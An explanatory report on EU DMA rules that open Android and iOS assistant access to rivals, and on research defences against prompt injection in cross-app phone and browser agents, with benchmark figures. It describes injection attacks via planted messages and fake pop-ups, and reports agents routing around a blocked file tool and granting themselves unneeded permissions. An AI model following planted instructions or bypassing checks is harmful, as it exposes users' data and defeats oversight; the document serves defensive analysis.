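Google has a stronger point about the features that certification doesn't cover, such as live data from the screen. To get that data, a rival assistant must ask for the user's consent on the same terms as Google, but it doesn't have to show that it can resist a planted instruction. An assistant that can only watch the screen can't press "Book", but it can still send what it sees to its maker's servers.

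On 28 September 2026, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision (case T-639/26). At the beginning of December, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, listed no later step. The case doesn't suspend the decision, so the 2027 dates stand unless the court orders otherwise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying that the Commission's decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", but most of the company's public argument concerns a separate order to share search data.

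The legal dispute may depend on how the court interprets the word "integrity". Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its operating system, and in the earlier Apple decision the Commission said that lawmakers had considered and rejected adding security and privacy as separate grounds. If the court agrees, Google will have to show that rival assistants endanger Android itself, not just that they might mishandle a user's messages.

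Google could also comply by taking features away. The Daring Fireball post *European Commission* (2026) suggests that Google might reduce Gemini's privileges in the EU to those of an ordinary app. Assistants there would then compete on equal terms, but none could book a car. The post also predicts that new assistant features will reach the EU late or never, because Google can't launch them there until rivals can use them too.

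### Apple and Siri

In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that the new Siri would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. Apple said the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to let any virtual assistant read private data and control other apps as soon as the new Siri launched there, without the protections users need.

Apple had proposed a *Trusted System Agent*, a go-between that Apple itself would run. In a response to the consultation on Google's draft measures, Apple (2026) describes a similar design, in which a rival assistant passes its request to an agent in the operating system. For the restaurant errand, ChatGPT would ask Apple's agent to find the address and book the car. The agent could do both and return only the arrival time, so ChatGPT would not need to see the chat.

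This would protect private data better than giving ChatGPT access to the screen, but it would make every rival depend on Apple's agent. If that agent couldn't operate the ride app, no competitor could do better by building a more capable one. Apple could also see what its competitors' customers were asking for. Apple wanted to introduce the system gradually over 18 months, while Siri was already available in the EU. If that period had begun with iOS 27 in the autumn of 2026, rivals would have waited until the spring of 2028 for the full system.

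Apple says the Commission rejected all its proposals. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026), said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching Siri and that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions". Both accounts can be true if Apple made proposals that the Commission thought fell short of the law. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on 30 June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that Siri was still blocked on EU iPhones afterwards.

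The new Siri is available to EU users on the Mac, where other companies' agents can already read the screen and click in any app with the user's permission. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that this makes Apple's security concerns ring "a little hollow". Apple has since begun to tighten those permissions, so it seems worried about agents on the Mac too, but it hasn't removed Siri from the Mac in the meantime.

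The difference in treatment is also clearest on the Mac. Heer notes that Siri and Apple Intelligence can use an app on macOS 27 unless the user excludes it, while another company's agent has to ask for access. A user with 40 apps who wants an assistant to use only two of them must make 38 exclusions for Siri but only two approvals for another agent. Siri is easier for someone who wants an assistant to use every app, because it needs no action.

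Apple justifies stricter rules on other agents by the risk to users' own data and to the privacy of the people they write to. Heer accepts that Apple has grounds to trust its own software, and that Mac users have agreed to its licence and privacy policy. But the friend who sent the restaurant's address hasn't agreed to let either Siri or ChatGPT read the message. Heer doesn't think Apple is tightening access to protect Siri, though he expects it to have that effect, and he argues that Siri might have improved sooner if it had faced competition on Apple's devices.

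### Whether equal access widens the attack surface

Each additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another piece of software to try to trick. This enlarges the system's *attack surface*, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Suppose each assistant on a phone has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others. A user with three assistants then has about a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³) that at least one of them will be hijacked that year.

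But a user who replaces Gemini with a rival still has one assistant, so the risk rises only if the rival is easier to hijack, and falls if it is harder. The Commission's decision lets several assistants have access at once, which makes the 5.9% case possible, but users don't have to install three.

Equal access could reduce the risk for some people. An Android user who wants a different agent today can install one from outside Google Play and turn on an accessibility service, but that agent runs without Computer Control's safeguards. Probably far fewer people do this now than would use a rival assistant once it became easy, though, so the total number of phones exposed would still grow.

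Apple's response to the consultation describes a more direct danger, a malicious app that poses as an assistant. The user opens it with a long press while looking at a banking app. The fake assistant receives a screenshot, draws a copy of the bank's login page over the real one and collects the password. The final decision doesn't fully prevent this, because the long press isn't among the features that need certification. The user would still have to install and choose the fake assistant, as with most phone malware.

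Apple also complained that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew was misbehaving. The final decision lets Google suspend an assistant, but only from the five restricted features. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, had suggested in April that deep access should depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. One advantage over Google's own programme would be that Google's competitors would not have to persuade Google that they are safe.

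### Whether a preinstalled assistant avoids the risks

Apple argues that the maker of an operating system has a reason to look after its users that an app developer may lack. Preinstallation does help guard against malicious assistants. Users know who made the assistant, a counterfeit can't easily replace it, and a company that sells phones has a lot to lose if its assistant steals data.

Restricting who may build an OS-wide assistant does little against deceptive content on the screen, which can also mislead an honest company's model. Google warns of this danger for Gemini, and such content misled Doubao in tests even though the assistant came with the phone.

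To show how agents can leak data, Apple itself cites a flaw that let a malicious email hijack Microsoft's Copilot, and another in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI systems, where excessive default permissions exposed a project's data. Microsoft and Google both own operating systems, so these examples don't support the idea that platform owners avoid such mistakes, and neither does the first version of Microsoft's Recall. The examples don't measure how safe Gemini or Siri is, because Copilot and Vertex AI aren't phone assistants.

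Restricting another company's assistant to declared actions, as Siri is, would limit the damage from hijacking just as well. Apple also has commercial objections to opening its system. In its response to the consultation, it complains that rivals would benefit from costly technology for free, and says that on-device models cost billions of dollars to develop. Its security concerns may still be sincere, but a security rule Apple writes for its competitors needs outside scrutiny.

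Android's certification programme offers a way to check such a rule. Google's conditions must be non-discriminatory, so Google would have trouble defending a test of resistance to prompt injection that Gemini couldn't pass. If Google published Gemini's results on the same test, users could compare the preinstalled assistant with its rivals.

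## Designs that restore boundaries around a cross-app agent

Certification doesn't stop a model from following a planted instruction, so researchers are designing systems that limit the damage when a model follows one. Some systems set permissions for each task, some track where data came from, and some give each app its own model.

All of these designs put the checks outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies three old criteria for any component that enforces access rules: programs can't bypass it, they can't tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. A rule in the model's prompt, such as "never open the banking app", meets none of them. An outside check can also be bypassed if it covers only one tool. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested had checks attached to individual tools, so a file change that the file tool refused went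 through the command line instead.

### Permissions for one task

An agent can't be relied on to set its own permissions. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes phone agents that grant permissions a task doesn't need, because accepting the pop-ups helps them finish.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, present CSAgent, which moves this decision to the time when developers build the app:

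1. A language model reads the app's documentation or source code and lists the functions an agent could trigger, along with the purposes a user might have for each. A user might delete a file to clear out temporary files, for example, or to remove one particular file.
2. The model drafts conditions for each purpose, and the developer can edit them. To clear out temporary files, the file must be old and in a temporary folder. To remove a particular file, the user must have named it.
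3. When the user makes a request, another model picks the matching purposes from the list. It works from the request, so text in a message shouldn't affect its choice.
4. Before each action, a service in the operating system checks the conditions. If one fails, the service blocks the action, and it can ask the user or give the agent a hint about what to do instead.

For agents that work through the screen, the service finds the element under the click in the interface tree and matches it to a function in the app's code. A tap at a certain position then becomes "delete file", which a rule can check. The matching requires the source code, so in practice each app's developer would have to do it.

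On AgentDojo, a set of assistant tasks with planted instructions, CSAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.0%. The agent also completed fewer of the user's own tasks under attack, down from 53.8% to 35.5%, mainly because many of them depend on emails or web pages, which Gong and colleagues treated as untrusted.

The paper's headline figures look better than this. It reports that CSAgent blocks 99.36% of attacks, but that is a geometric mean over three benchmarks, which gives a lot of weight to the best result. The ordinary average is about 98.9%. The reported delay of 6.83% is similarly unrepresentative of AgentDojo, where the delay was 48%. On AndroidWorld, only 1.2% of harmful actions got through, but Gong and colleagues made these tests by pairing requests with actions that didn't match them, so the tests didn't include attacks on a working agent.

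### Tracking where data came from

In the restaurant errand, the friend's message should be able to set the car's destination but not start a search of the user's email. To enforce this, a system has to track which data came from the message.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control (rules the agent can't change). It draws a graph of each request, with arrows from every source to the agent and from the agent to every tool it calls. One sample rule blocks an agent that has read unverified outside content from changing or running anything of moderate or high sensitivity.

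No attack in AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% succeeded against the same agent without protection. In a separate test of harmless tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

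In the restaurant errand, the agent also reads a message and then books something. If the chat counts as unverified, the sample rule would block the car booking. A rule can instead require the user's approval, but the user may answer "always allow this pattern". That answer would probably let a later hostile message send a car somewhere else, because the message would follow the same path from the chat to the ride app.

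SPIDES (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for browser agents, tracks smaller pieces of data. Website operators mark which parts of a page they vouch for and who may read the confidential parts. The agent sees a placeholder instead of an untrusted review or message, and can copy the placeholder into a form without reading the text. It can read the text if it needs to, but must then get the user's approval before clicking anything on a site where the user may have an account.

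Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 websites they built, assuming that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads planted text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded with any of the five models, and the agents completed between 67% and 86% of the harmless tasks. SOPGuard, a competing system that asks for approval only when data moves from one site to another, let through 53% to 73% of the attacks. It can miss attacks that stay within one site, such as posting the user's account details in a public comment.

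SPIDES prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. The tests assumed an ideal user who always spots the dangerous request, but real users would miss some. *AOHP* (2026) applies a similar approach to Android. Its system tracks sensitive data through app screens and files and also relies on the user's approval.

### A separate model for each app

If each app has its own model, text in the chat app can't directly mislead the model that handles email. IsolateGPT, an earlier research system, gives each tool its own model, and a central model called the hub plans the task and hands out the steps. If one of the tool models tries to use a tool outside the plan, the system raises an alarm.

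Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT against their own system. It stopped nearly all the planted instructions in AgentDojo, but did much worse on ordinary tasks that needed several tools. The table shows the share of tool calls that were correct and the average time per task:

| Tools needed | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3%, 10.8 s | 54.0%, 22.0 s | 74.7%, 9.0 s |
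| Two | 79.3%, 10.4 s | 37.3%, 34.1 s | 71.3%, 11.2 s |
| Three or more | 63.4%, 15.5 s | 37.3%, 64.4 s | 67.9%, 12.8 s |

IsolateGPT also treated 18% of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks, and these are the tasks people want a cross-app agent for. The hub is vulnerable too, because nothing isolates it from what it reads. When Ji and colleagues planted instructions in a database that the hub consulted, 43% to 55% of the attacks succeeded.

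*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system that divides the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request and never sees the screen. Before the task starts, it writes a complete program with branches for what might appear, about 40 of them on average. A second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as where a button is or whether a cookie banner is showing. Because the program is already complete, an instruction planted on the screen can't add a step to it.

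But an attacker can still influence the answers. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a step for closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. In the restaurant errand, an attacker could similarly change the address.

The separation also makes the agent less capable. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The abstract reports the 57% figure, which is achievable in practice only if the successful attempt can be identified.

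### Aura, a phone built around agents

Aura, the phone system that Zou and colleagues propose, combines all three methods and does away with screen control. It has three parts:

- The *System Agent* interprets the request and plans the task, but can't operate apps.
- An *App Agent* for each app runs in that app's sandbox and receives only the information it needs for its step.
- The *Agent Kernel*, a protected part of the operating system, carries every message between them and checks it.

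Each agent has a signed identity card that lists its maximum permissions and the internet addresses it may contact. A friend's message might contain a restaurant's address and a planted instruction for AI assistants to share something from the user's email.

1. The System Agent plans to get the address from the chat app's agent, book through the ride app's agent and reply through the chat app's agent.
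2. The kernel checks the identity cards. A counterfeit ride app has no valid card, so it never receives the address.
3. The chat app's agent returns the message. The kernel marks it as *tainted*, because it came from outside, and wraps it in tags that tell the System Agent to treat it as data.
4. If the System Agent obeys the planted line anyway, it adds an email search to its plan. It is supposed to compare the plan with the user's request and notice that the search doesn't belong, but a model that has just been fooled may miss this.
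5. If the search goes ahead, the email text that comes back is tainted too. Sending a message is a critical action, and the kernel stops any critical action that uses tainted data. It shows the user what is about to be sent, and the user refuses.

The list of permitted internet addresses doesn't help here, because the chat app is allowed to contact its own servers.

The rule in step 5 also interrupts the legitimate errand. "14 Mill Street" came from the friend's message, so the address is tainted and the kernel holds the booking until the user approves it. The arrival time comes from the ride app, so the reply needs approval too. The user may approve out of habit. They may also not notice if an attacker has changed the address, since people often ask an agent to find an address because they don't know it.

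Zou and colleagues compared Aura with the two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench:

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task | Failures on high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 | 441 s | 19 of 45 |
| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 | 513 s | 18 of 45 |
| Aura | 33 of 35 | 69 s | 2 of 45 |

These results are weak evidence that Aura would stop the attack in the example. Doubao had already resisted all the planted instructions in this set, so the whole improvement came from other kinds of task, such as refusing to endorse hate speech.

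The comparison also favours Aura because it ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of the apps' functions, while Doubao had to work through real screens. Aura probably saved most of the time by not processing screenshots. The kernel's checks can only add time, but Zou and colleagues don't report how much.

Aura failed two ordinary tasks. In one, the model that the kernel uses to judge risky actions blocked a harmless one. In the other, the System Agent kept calling the same function until it ran out of time. Zou and colleagues suggest an optional faster mode, in which the kernel checks the first action of a given type before it runs and later ones while they run. If a later check fails, the user gets an alert, but an action such as sending a message may already be complete.

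Aura needs every app to supply an agent, so it has the same coverage problem as declared functions. The kernel also can't inspect what happens inside an app's agent. It can approve "post a comment" without information about which post the comment will endorse, so Zou and colleagues leave that check to the app's developer.

### Unlabelled pixels and unstated permissions

These systems work best when data arrives with a label, and screenshots have none. In a screenshot of a chat, the friend's messages, the app's buttons and a bank notification are all pixels. Knowing which app is on the screen helps only a little, because the planted instruction and the address come from the same app. Zverev and colleagues point out that only a site's operator knows which parts of a page its users wrote.

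A click is also hard to label, so Foerster and colleagues left out rules about data. Liu and colleagues' click checker blocked a legitimate "Send" and a deletion the user had asked for.

Models paraphrase and combine what they read, so a summary may lose even good labels from its sources (*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026). Treating everything the model derives from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer, but would block much useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has good reason to follow instructions in outside documentation.

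The user's request leaves gaps too. "Book a car there and reply with the arrival time" allows the address to go to the ride company, but it doesn't specify whether the reply may name the pickup point, which could be a fertility clinic. A rule that lets data pass from the ride app to the chat would let the clinic's name through with the arrival time. SPIDES would probably let it through as well, because it allows confidential data to go anywhere as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent. To handle this correctly, a system would have to know whether this user wants this friend to hear about the clinic.
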